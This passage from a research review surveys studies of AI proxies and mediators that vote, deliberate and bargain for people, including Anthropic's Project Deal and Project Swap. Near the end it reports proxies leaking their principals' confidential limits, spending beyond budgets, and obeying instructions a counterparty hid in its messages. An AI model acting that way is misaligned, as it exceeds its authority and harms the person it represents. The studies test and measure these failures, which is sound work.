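### Making lies expensive

Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to let the assistant learn from choices that matter to people in their own right. They call such an arrangement collegial. Suppose that before booking the joint holiday, the assistant watches where Ana, Ben and Carla each go for a weekend alone, and treats those trips as votes. A person's total reward is then

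β × (reward from their own choice) + (reward from the assistant's choice)

where β is the weight of their own choice. With β = 1, Ana gets 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 by going to the beach and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by going to the mountains, so she no longer wants to mislead the assistant. Somebody who values the beach at 0.52 and the mountains at 0.48 would still do so, because a dull weekend costs them only 0.04. They would need about four such weekends before honesty paid.

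Fickinger and colleagues calculate how common these cases are in a vote with three people and three options. If every way of dividing a total value of 1 among the options is equally likely, a third of people could sometimes gain by misstating their first choice. With β = 1, the proportion falls to a ninth. They also prove that if rewards are whole numbers no higher than *M*, any β above *M* makes honesty best under every rule, since the penalty for a lie is at least β and the gain is at most *M*.

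This condition is hard to meet. If rewards run up to 10, people's own choices must count more than ten times as much as the assistant's, which leaves the assistant little to add. In a simulation of two people teaching a robot to move around a grid, the strategic one became honest only when β was above about 100. The idea is more useful for choosing where an assistant should get its data. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist remarks on Twitter. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for such remarks.

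An assistant can still learn too little from honest choices. Two people who each go to their favourite place never show that both would be fairly happy with the middle option. Knowing the favourite is enough with one person, but an assistant that knows only the favourites of several people can keep losing value for as long as it acts. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose an assistant that lets people choose repeatedly and carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. Impatient people will choose their favourite first, then their second favourite, and so on, which reveals their whole ranking.

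### A mediator that people can decline

People may not want to leave the whole decision to the assistant. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) propose a shared agent, called a mediator, that acts only for those who ask it to. Each player submits a move and states whether the mediator may change it. The mediator calculates the payoff each player would get from the submitted moves. It then looks for moves that would give the delegating players the highest total payoff without making any of them worse off than under the submitted moves, while leaving everyone else's moves unchanged.

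In a prisoner's dilemma, this gives the following payoffs:

| Moves submitted | If at most one player delegates | If both delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two players who each submit "defect" and delegate end up cooperating. If one withdraws, the other's defection stands, so neither risks being the only one to cooperate. McAleer and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, delegating a move is never worse than playing it oneself.

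With more players, the guarantee is only that delegating players get at least what they would get if nobody delegated. A player might do better still by staying out while others delegate. Suppose each of three people can give up 2 to provide a benefit of 1.5 to everyone, themselves included. Without a mediator, nobody contributes. If all three delegate, all contribute and each gains 2.5. But if one stays out, the mediator still has the other two contribute, because each of them gains 1, and the one who stayed out gains 3.

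An older design deals with this by punishing anyone who refuses to delegate. The mediator uses the other players' moves to hurt that person as much as possible, even if that also hurts the players who delegated. In simulations with learning algorithms, the threat of punishment often kept the players from delegating at all. In a game where two players had to keep a river clean so that apples would grow, they always learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator and never to the punishing one.

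The Pareto mediator needs to know how much the people it acts for value each outcome. An assistant in a multi-principal assistance game has to learn the same thing. McAleer and colleagues tested the effect of poor information in a simulated booking service for 300 restaurants, with tastes estimated from Yelp reviews. When the estimates were correct, the mediator did nearly as well as a central planner who assigned everyone a table. When private tastes that the service couldn't see counted for more than the estimates, the mediator did much better than the planner, because players could ignore the mediator and choose for themselves.

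### What it means to represent someone

Alternatively, each person can have a proxy, with a procedure such as a vote or a mediated discussion combining what the proxies contribute. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring a proxy to say what its principal would have said is too strict, because a proxy can word a request differently without affecting the result. They argue that it is also too lax, because small differences in what a proxy says can add up over several rounds.

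They instead define representation by its effect on the outcome. They call the procedure that turns people's contributions into a decision a mechanism. A proxy represents a person if replacing the person with the proxy leads to outcomes of equal expected value. The measure of failure is the largest gap over a whole class of mechanisms and of ways to value outcomes:

gap = largest difference between (expected value with the person) and (expected value with the proxy)

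How well a proxy represents someone depends heavily on the class of mechanisms considered. If a committee ignores one of its members, any proxy would represent that member perfectly in that committee, and a bad proxy could be detected only by testing it with other mechanisms.

Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on data from 1,662 discussions of political questions among 2,290 British participants, who met in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. They trained language models on most of these discussions, then used the models to write the participants' critiques in the rest. The participants' other contributions, including their original opinions, were still their own.

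Jarrett and colleagues trained a model on such critiques. It could replace one participant, or the whole group, with little or no loss in the estimated value of the final statement. Models without this training did significantly worse. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The trained model with 30 billion parameters generated a critique that included this concern, while the one with 1 billion generated only a comment that the draft captured the nuances well.

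Replacing a single critique was an easy test because the mediator tended to disregard critiques that differed from the others. Replacing all the critiques revealed larger differences between the models. Another model, rather than the participants, estimated how much each person would have agreed with the new statement. Jarrett and colleagues also trained their proxies to imitate people's words, but judged them by outcomes. They intended the proxies for simulating discussions, not for replacing people in real decisions.

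### How much to tell a proxy

A proxy can represent only the preferences it knows about, and explaining them takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model this as a game between two people, Alice and Bob, who each choose how much to reveal to their own proxy. Without any information, a proxy assumes that its principal has typical preferences, μ. If the principal's true preference is θ and they reveal a share α, the proxy on average acts on

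λ(α) × θ + (1 − λ(α)) × μ

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as α does. The group's decision is the average of what the two proxies express. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their own preference, plus the cost of what they revealed.

In the shared house, suppose the proxies assume that everyone wants 20 degrees. In Chen and colleagues' numerical version, λ(α) = α and revealing α costs −ln(1 − α). Solving for the Nash equilibrium gives:

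| Alice wants | Bob wants | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Result with proxies | Result if both take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 23 | 67% | 67% | 22.0 | 23 |
| 23 | 17 | 89% | 89% | 20.0 | 20 |
| 23 | 21 | 81% | 0% | 21.2 | 22 |

In the first row, Alice and Bob want the same temperature but don't get it, because each relies partly on the other to move the decision away from 20 and so reveals too little. In the second row, their preferences are opposed, so each reveals more to counter the other's influence, and the result is the same as if they had taken part themselves. The main finding is that people with opposing preferences reveal more to their proxies than people who agree. In the third row, Bob tells his proxy nothing, and the result is closer to his preference than if he had taken part himself, because Alice's proxy represents her imperfectly.

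Taking part directly is also a burden. If a result one degree away from a person's preference counts as a loss of 1, proxies are better for the pair as a whole when that burden is above about 2.1 per person in the first row, 2.2 in the second and 1.4 in the third. Chen and colleagues also find that nobody ever reveals everything, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that full disclosure carries an infinite penalty. More importantly, people in the model can withhold information but can't lie. If they could lie, Alice would have the same reason to exaggerate to her proxy as she had with the shared thermostat, because the decision is an average. This differs from misleading a learning proxy to change how a rival's proxy adapts, because Alice's exaggeration would work even if Bob's proxy never adapted.

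Evidence from an existing platform supports part of the model. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents discuss questions on behalf of their users. An agent can interview its user about a topic before joining a discussion, or join without an interview and rely on what it remembers about the user. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more similar to others in the same discussion (0.745 on average, where 1 means identical in meaning) than opinions based on an interview were (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. We would expect this if the agents were falling back on a common μ.

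But agents with longer user profiles wrote opinions that were no more distinctive, and if anything slightly less so. So λ may depend less on how much a person reveals than on whether that information is relevant to the question. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews, and users who direct their agents to a topic may have more unusual views about it.

### Proxies that ask the right questions

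A person with many options can't describe them all. In a combinatorial auction, bidders compete for bundles of items, and six items make 63 possible bundles. Values don't simply add up, because a second pair of headphones is worth less than the first while a tablet and its pencil are worth more together. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, gave each bidder a proxy that keeps a list of estimated values. The auction works as follows:

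1. Each proxy submits its list, and the auctioneer calculates prices and the best division of the items.
2. Each proxy finds out whether its bidder is satisfied with their bundle at those prices.
3. The proxies of unsatisfied bidders update their lists, and the process repeats until everyone is satisfied.

The classical proxy asks only structured questions, such as what a bundle is worth or whether the bidder would prefer another one. It needed about ten interactions per bidder before the auction reached 75 per cent of the highest possible total value. A language-model proxy that also estimated the values of bundles it hadn't asked about needed four, or two when it began with an open question about what the bidder wanted. A language model that chose the questions but made no estimates did no better than the classical proxy, so the benefit came from the estimates.

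The classical questions were still useful for the last part of the gain. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that switched to them after ten rounds and eventually reached the best division of the items. The hybrid needed about ten more interactions than the classical proxy to learn a bidder's values exactly.

The language model GPT-4o mini played both the bidders and their proxies, with 27 bidders in nine groups of three. A model may guess the preferences of a copy of itself more easily than those of a person. Huang and colleagues showed that a Google model interpreted the bidders' descriptions in much the same way, but this doesn't show that people's preferences would be as tidy. The bidders also answered truthfully, so the experiment tests how quickly a proxy can learn and leaves out any reasons bidders might have to mislead it.

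Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, tested a proxy that needs even less input from each person. Simulated students filled in a form about which university courses they wanted and wrote one description of their preferences. For each student, a proxy then compared about 300 pairs of timetables and chose the better one in each pair. It was right about 72 per cent of the time, and the student's timetable was worth 19.3 per cent more than with the form alone. In tests with artificial error rates, a proxy that was right 60 per cent of the time still helped a little, but one that was right 55 per cent of the time made the timetable 14 per cent worse. Every course in these tests had unlimited places, so the students never competed for them. The gain might be smaller if they did.

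### The two designs compared

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans try three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities for AI safety. In the first, a single AI interviewed the participant and then wrote the budget by itself, taking four simulated people into account. In the second, a proxy interviewed the participant and then argued for them in a discussion with the simulated people's proxies. In the third, the participant joined that discussion themselves.

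Participants rated the single AI 6.1, their own proxy 6.9 and taking part 7.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, so proxies closed a little over half of the gap between the single AI and taking part. In ratings during the process, they closed about 40 per cent. Anthis and colleagues report that proxies closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction, which matches their satisfaction questionnaire. For fairness, proxies closed 82 per cent of the gap, and the remaining difference from taking part could be due to chance.

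Participants generally thought that their proxies had represented them accurately, and differences in accuracy explained almost none of the preference for taking part. Some missed having a say after the interview, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Others found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when taking part themselves. Because all the other members were simulated, the study can't show how a group of real people would feel about a joint decision. Participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked them to compare proxies with a discussion among humans.

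People can have unequal influence on a group decision even when each has a proxy. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions given to each proxy and measured how close the final budget came to what that proxy's principal wanted. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on four equal shares, 20 per cent of the money is not where that person wanted it, so the similarity score is 80. Proxies had more influence if their principals told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the four other models. Telling a proxy to exaggerate its numbers was less effective than having it state them accurately, perhaps because an AI wrote the budget after weighing the arguments. Exaggerating would probably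 have helped if the budget had been an average of the proxies' numbers.

Low and colleagues compared the statements produced on Habermolt rather than people's satisfaction. Habermolt's agents propose and rank statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. Two language models judged whether each agent's user would prefer the winner or a statement that a single AI had written from the same opinions. The agents' statement won 62 per cent of comparisons according to one judge and 93 per cent according to the other, excluding cases where a judge's answer changed with the order of the statements. A single AI told to be specific wrote statements that were easier to turn into policy, but the judges disagreed sharply about whether these were representative. Against the original single-AI statements, they won 26 per cent of comparisons according to the first judge and 87 per cent according to the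 second.

The comparison covers only ten discussions, and the agents had weeks to develop their statements while the single AI had one attempt. No users judged the results. Habermolt lets users correct anything their agents write for them, and each week it emails them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the platform, 8 had ever revised one.

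## Markets in which proxies bargain for people

The agents on Habermolt write for real users but don't trade anything. In December 2025, the proxies in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) bought and sold their principals' belongings, from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Researchers can use markets like this one to study what limits a proxy in practice. Its principal may have told it too little, it may bargain badly, or the other side's proxy may be better.

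### A week of trading in one office

Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their proxy should behave. The answers became the proxy's standing instructions. One employee, for example, asked for a proxy that talked like a worn-out cowboy, and the proxy did so. For a week the proxies posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack. They could not ask the employees questions or have them approve deals.

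Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same employees and goods. In two of them, every proxy ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting a proxy that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees met and handed over goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets. Proxies in that market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees didn't learn which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had answered a survey.

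Opus proxies therefore arranged every exchange that took place, and the comparison of models uses two markets whose deals nobody carried out. Unlike most simulations, those markets still used the preferences of real people with real things to sell.

| Opus compared with Haiku | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
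| Price of the same item when Opus sells | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when Opus buys | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The median price was 12 dollars and the average 20, so a difference of two or three dollars is not trivial. A worn folding bicycle sold for 38 dollars when Haiku represented the seller and 65 when Opus did, with the same buyer, a gap ten times the average. Opus sellers got an average of 24.18 dollars from Haiku buyers and 18.63 from Opus buyers. That difference of 5.55 dollars is more than twice the estimated difference of 2.45 dollars for the same item, so the two kinds of pair were probably trading different goods. Anthropic also notes that the proxies chose which deals to make. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimates overstate how much better it was at haggling.

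The people with the weaker proxy didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a modest preference. The sums were also small. Someone who made five deals through Haiku lost about 13 dollars on the prices, plus the value of the deals Haiku failed to make.

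Even so, these participants could see all four sets of results, whereas an ordinary customer sees only one. A seller who hears that the old bicycle sold for 38 dollars has no reason to think it could have sold for 65, and may well consider 38 fair for a bicycle in that condition. Almost half of the participants (46 per cent) said they would pay for such a service, although people who volunteer to test their own employer's product are likely to view it favourably.

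### What a short chat leaves out

One proxy bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but lacked the information that he already had that snowboard, which he could have quickly supplied if the proxy had been able to consult him.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much proxies miss in this way. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and sent a proxy to trade with other people's proxies. They also ranked ten books. The proxy's ranking of those books agreed with the person's on the order of 61 per cent of pairs.

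Ten books make 45 pairs. A random ranking would match the person's on half of them, or 22.5 on average, and 61 per cent is about 27.5, which is five pairs better than chance. A proxy would get the same score if it knew the right order for 22 per cent of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest:

0.22 + 0.78 × ½ = 0.61

What this is worth depends on what the proxy does with the ranking. Suppose the person's liking for the books and the proxy's estimates of it both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of *r* between them. The expected share of matching pairs is then

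½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

which equals 0.61 when *r* is about 0.34. Under this assumption, the proxy's first choice is worth about a third of the way from a random book to the person's favourite. On average it would be their fourth favourite of the ten, whereas a random pick would come between fifth and sixth. That is useful for a free summer read and rather poor for choosing a flat. In the simulated course allocation by Soumalias and colleagues, proxies that judged 60 per cent of pairs correctly helped the students only a little.

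A score of 100 per cent is an unrealistic target, though, because most people who ranked ten books twice would probably order some of the middling ones differently the second time.

Anthropic found that the proxies traded well given the information they had, and that the market fell short mostly because that information was incomplete. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best possible distribution of the books would be worth 100 to the participants together. A planner with only the proxies' information could reach 70, and the proxies' own trading reaches 65. Missing information then accounts for a loss of 30 and poor trading for a loss of 5. Replacing each proxy with a better negotiator could recover at most 5, while a longer chat could recover some of the 30. In delegation games, the loss from missing information counts as a loss of alignment, and the loss from poor trading as a loss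 of capability.

Book swaps favour this result because the value of a trade depends almost entirely on who ends up with which book. By contrast, a buyer who has already picked out a bicycle has decided what they like and mostly has the price left to negotiate.

### Tone, prices and playbooks

Participants in Project Deal gave their proxies very different advice about bargaining. One wanted colleagues to think of him as nice, and another wanted the proxy to start with very low offers. To test whether this mattered, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Those participants' goods were not significantly more likely to sell (5.2 points, *p* = 0.43), and as buyers they paid 56 cents more, which was also not a significant difference (*p* = 0.78). As sellers they got about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also asked for about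 26 dollars more in their interviews, which accounts for nearly all of the gain. Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The *p*-value implies that aggressive instructions could have changed what buyers paid by anything from about 3 dollars less to more than 4 dollars more. That range includes the 2.45 dollars that buyers saved by having Opus. An asking price is also an instruction. Sellers who asked for more may have got more because they owned better things or because they told their proxies to aim higher. Anthropic adjusts for the asking price, which leaves mainly the effect of tone.

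Project Swap tested the question again with much more data. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions, and the model again affected how well a proxy negotiated more than the instructions did. But Anthropic wrote the instructions for these re-runs, so the results don't show how much proxies would differ if hundreds of people each wrote their own.

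Imas, Lee and Misra studied this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) and found that the instructions mattered a great deal. Participants wrote prompts for two proxies, one to sell a used Toyota Camry and one to buy it. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for 18,000 dollars, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for 22,000, leaving 4,000 dollars to divide. The car was hypothetical, but participants earned a bonus of one dollar for every 1,000 that their two proxies gained on average. If the selling proxy got 20,400 and the buying proxy paid 20,200, the gains were 2,400 and 1,800, and the bonus was 2.10 dollars. Everyone saw examples of good and bad prompts and could test drafts in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

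Outcomes varied at least as much as when people haggled over the car themselves, even though everyone had the same goal, the same car and the same limits. Some of this variation is noise, because a language model given the same prompt twice can bargain differently. But participants' traits, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 per cent of it, although the proxies knew nothing about their principals except what the prompts contained. A numerical summary of the prompts' text explained 63 per cent. Some traits that helped people in direct negotiations hurt them when they delegated, or the reverse. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct a proxy well "machine fluency", and expect it to become a new source of inequality. They also report that better models made little difference.

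Anthropic acknowledges the tension between these results and its own, and a third study helps explain it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports on 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The prompts stated each side's discount factor, the share of a deal's value it would keep after another round of waiting, which measures how patient it is. A company can give its proxy a number that doesn't match its real costs, much as Kolumbus and Nisan's firms misreport theirs. Among the factors the researchers varied, patience accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains.

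| | Whom the proxies represented | Who wrote the instructions | What affected the terms most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | Employees with their own goods | Claude, from an interview | The model |
| Project Swap, re-runs | The same employees' preferences, without them | Anthropic | The model |
| *Agentic Interactions* | People with an imaginary car and a real bonus | The participants, after testing | The prompt |
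| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Nobody | The researchers | The stated patience |

The results conflict partly because the studies allowed different things to vary. The 63 per cent is a share of the variation among people who were all selling the same car, so little besides the prompt could affect the price. In Project Deal, Claude turned every interview into a prompt, which probably reduced differences in how well people give instructions. Anthropic also looked at one feature of the instructions, whether they were aggressive, while the numerical summary covers everything in a prompt, including any opening offer or schedule of concessions.

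Both results can therefore be right, since giving a proxy a worked-out plan may do a lot even if telling it to be tough does little. This would also explain why better models helped in one case and hardly at all in the other. In the notation of the bicycle sale, a proxy's action is π(*m*, *h*), where *m* is the instruction and π the proxy's own rule. "Negotiate hard" leaves nearly every decision to π, so the choice between Opus and Haiku matters. A playbook that states what to offer in each round leaves fewer decisions to π. One could test this explanation by giving both models the same detailed playbook and seeing whether the price gap shrinks.

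The patience result comes from a setting in which both proxies knew both discount factors, so a company that made its proxy patient also revealed this to the other side. Like the buyer's visible limit of 70, the instruction could work by changing what the counterparty expected. A private instruction to be patient might achieve less.

Tone may still influence whether proxies reach a deal at all. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on an open competition with more than 180,000 negotiations. Proxies whose messages were positive, grateful and full of questions reached more deals and more valuable ones, and long conversations more often ended without agreement. These correlations don't establish that tone or length affects the outcome, because a proxy has more reason to express thanks when the other side is conceding, and negotiations that are going badly tend to take longer.

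### Comparing proxies with the theory

The supply-chain study can also show how far proxies fall short of ideal bargaining, which can't be measured in a market of real belongings. A buyer who knows the demand for a product negotiates with a seller who doesn't, and they have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. This game has a known perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's plan is the best given its beliefs, and each side updates those beliefs correctly from the other's offers. The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba the payoff formulas and probabilities, then compared the models' bargaining with this equilibrium.

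The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the largest possible joint surplus, before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. If each round of waiting reduces a deal's value by 10 per cent, a deal in the third round is worth 81 per cent of the same deal in the first. With the study's discount factors, delay reduced the value of deals by between 21 and 34 per cent of the largest possible surplus. Two programs can exchange three offers in a minute, so few companies would lose that much in practice, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats the figure as a stress test. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75) but created more value before discounting (98.9 per cent of the maximum compared with 91.0).

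The split of that value depended on which company had made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. A Qwen proxy is therefore a bad choice for a seller. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to the other companies' strongest models. Google's strongest model got 67 per cent when it bought from the other companies' strongest models.

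Among models from the same company, the stronger one did tend to win. A buyer represented by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 37.9 per cent from a seller with the same model, and a buyer represented by the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2. This agrees with Opus's advantage over Haiku in Project Deal, which included only Claude models and so could not reveal differences between companies. Someone who upgrades to a more capable proxy from another company might get worse terms.

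The messages sent with the offers contribute to these differences. When two copies of GPT-5-mini bargained with each other, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent after the researchers allowed only numbers. Presumably, the buyers' own messages or the sellers' had led to worse deals for the buyers.

Earlier models differed even more. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine of them bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. The products and retail prices were real, but there were no real buyers or sellers, and a language model had estimated the sellers' costs. The choice of seller's proxy affected the discount much more than the choice of buyer's proxy. Discounts differed by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was selling, and by 14.9 points between the best and worst sellers when it was buying. If this still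 holds, shoppers are at a disadvantage, because a shop can gain more than its customers can by choosing a better proxy.

GPT-4o mini made the most profit per sale in these tests, but it lost so many sales that its total profit was lower than that of models that made less per sale. A seller who compared proxies only on their completed deals would therefore have chosen one that earned less overall.

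### Overspending and unreasonable deals

Zhu, Sun and colleagues gave each buyer's proxy one of five budgets. For a bicycle that retails at 100 and costs the seller 60, the budgets would be 120, 100, 80, 60 and 48. With a budget of 48, no deal can be acceptable to both sides, so the proxy should walk away. Some proxies bought anyway, with money their users didn't have. Some sellers' proxies accepted less than the product had cost, and some buyers' proxies offered more than the retail price even though they knew it. Other pairs kept haggling without progress until they ran out of rounds.

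A less obvious failure affected buyers with generous budgets. Their proxies settled early and paid more for the same products, despite instructions to get the lowest price. A buyer who can afford 120 may do better by telling the proxy 80. Kolumbus and Nisan's users gained from such lies because the rival's proxy adapted over thousands of rounds. Here the lie can help in a single negotiation because it corrects a weakness in the buyer's own proxy. As before, the buyer can also lose the sale by lying.

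Simple errors of this kind are rarer in stronger models. In the supply-chain negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2 per cent of the time. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. A few lines of ordinary code could have caught these contracts, because the payoff formula was known. There is no formula for how much a person would enjoy a particular item, so no such check could have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard.

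A proxy can also reach a profitable deal while breaching its duties to the principal. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, turned duties from agency law into automatic checks. Each of 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) negotiated refunds, medical bills, deposits and private sales for a simulated principal, whom it could ask for approval. A fixed program determined the counterparty's offers. An outcome counted as faithful if the result was right and the proxy had stayed within its authority and revealed nothing confidential. The models' rates of faithful outcomes ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. In 48 per cent of the agreements they reached, the proxy breached at least one duty, which a user who checked only whether there was a deal would not have noticed.

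The most damaging mistake was a single sentence telling the counterparty the principal's limit. Liu scores a deal as 0 if it only just meets that limit and 1 if it is the best a faithful proxy could get. A simple rule-based proxy averaged 0.70, but when Liu had it also reveal the limit, every deal landed exactly on the limit and scored 0. The language models revealed the limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. Some also obeyed instructions that the counterparty had hidden in its messages, such as an order to accept at once. Liu tried to fix one model, but neither warnings in the prompt nor a safeguard in the code helped much.

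These figures come from an unusually harsh test. Liu's counterparty exploits every disclosed limit, which current language models often fail to do, and the proxies were mostly small models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low. Project Deal was unusually gentle because colleagues were trading things they wanted to get rid of and nobody tried to trick anyone's proxy. A public marketplace would probably fall between the two, and closer to Liu's test once sellers learned which tactics work on proxies.

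This complicates the obvious remedy for Project Swap's main problem, which is to tell the proxy more. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) argues that sellers can learn from the tastes and personal details people give to a shopping agent. A buyer who explains that the old bicycle has broken down and the new one must arrive by Monday helps the proxy rule out slow deliveries, but also gives it a deadline to keep secret. In Liu's test, a proxy that revealed such a deadline could get at most half of the surplus.
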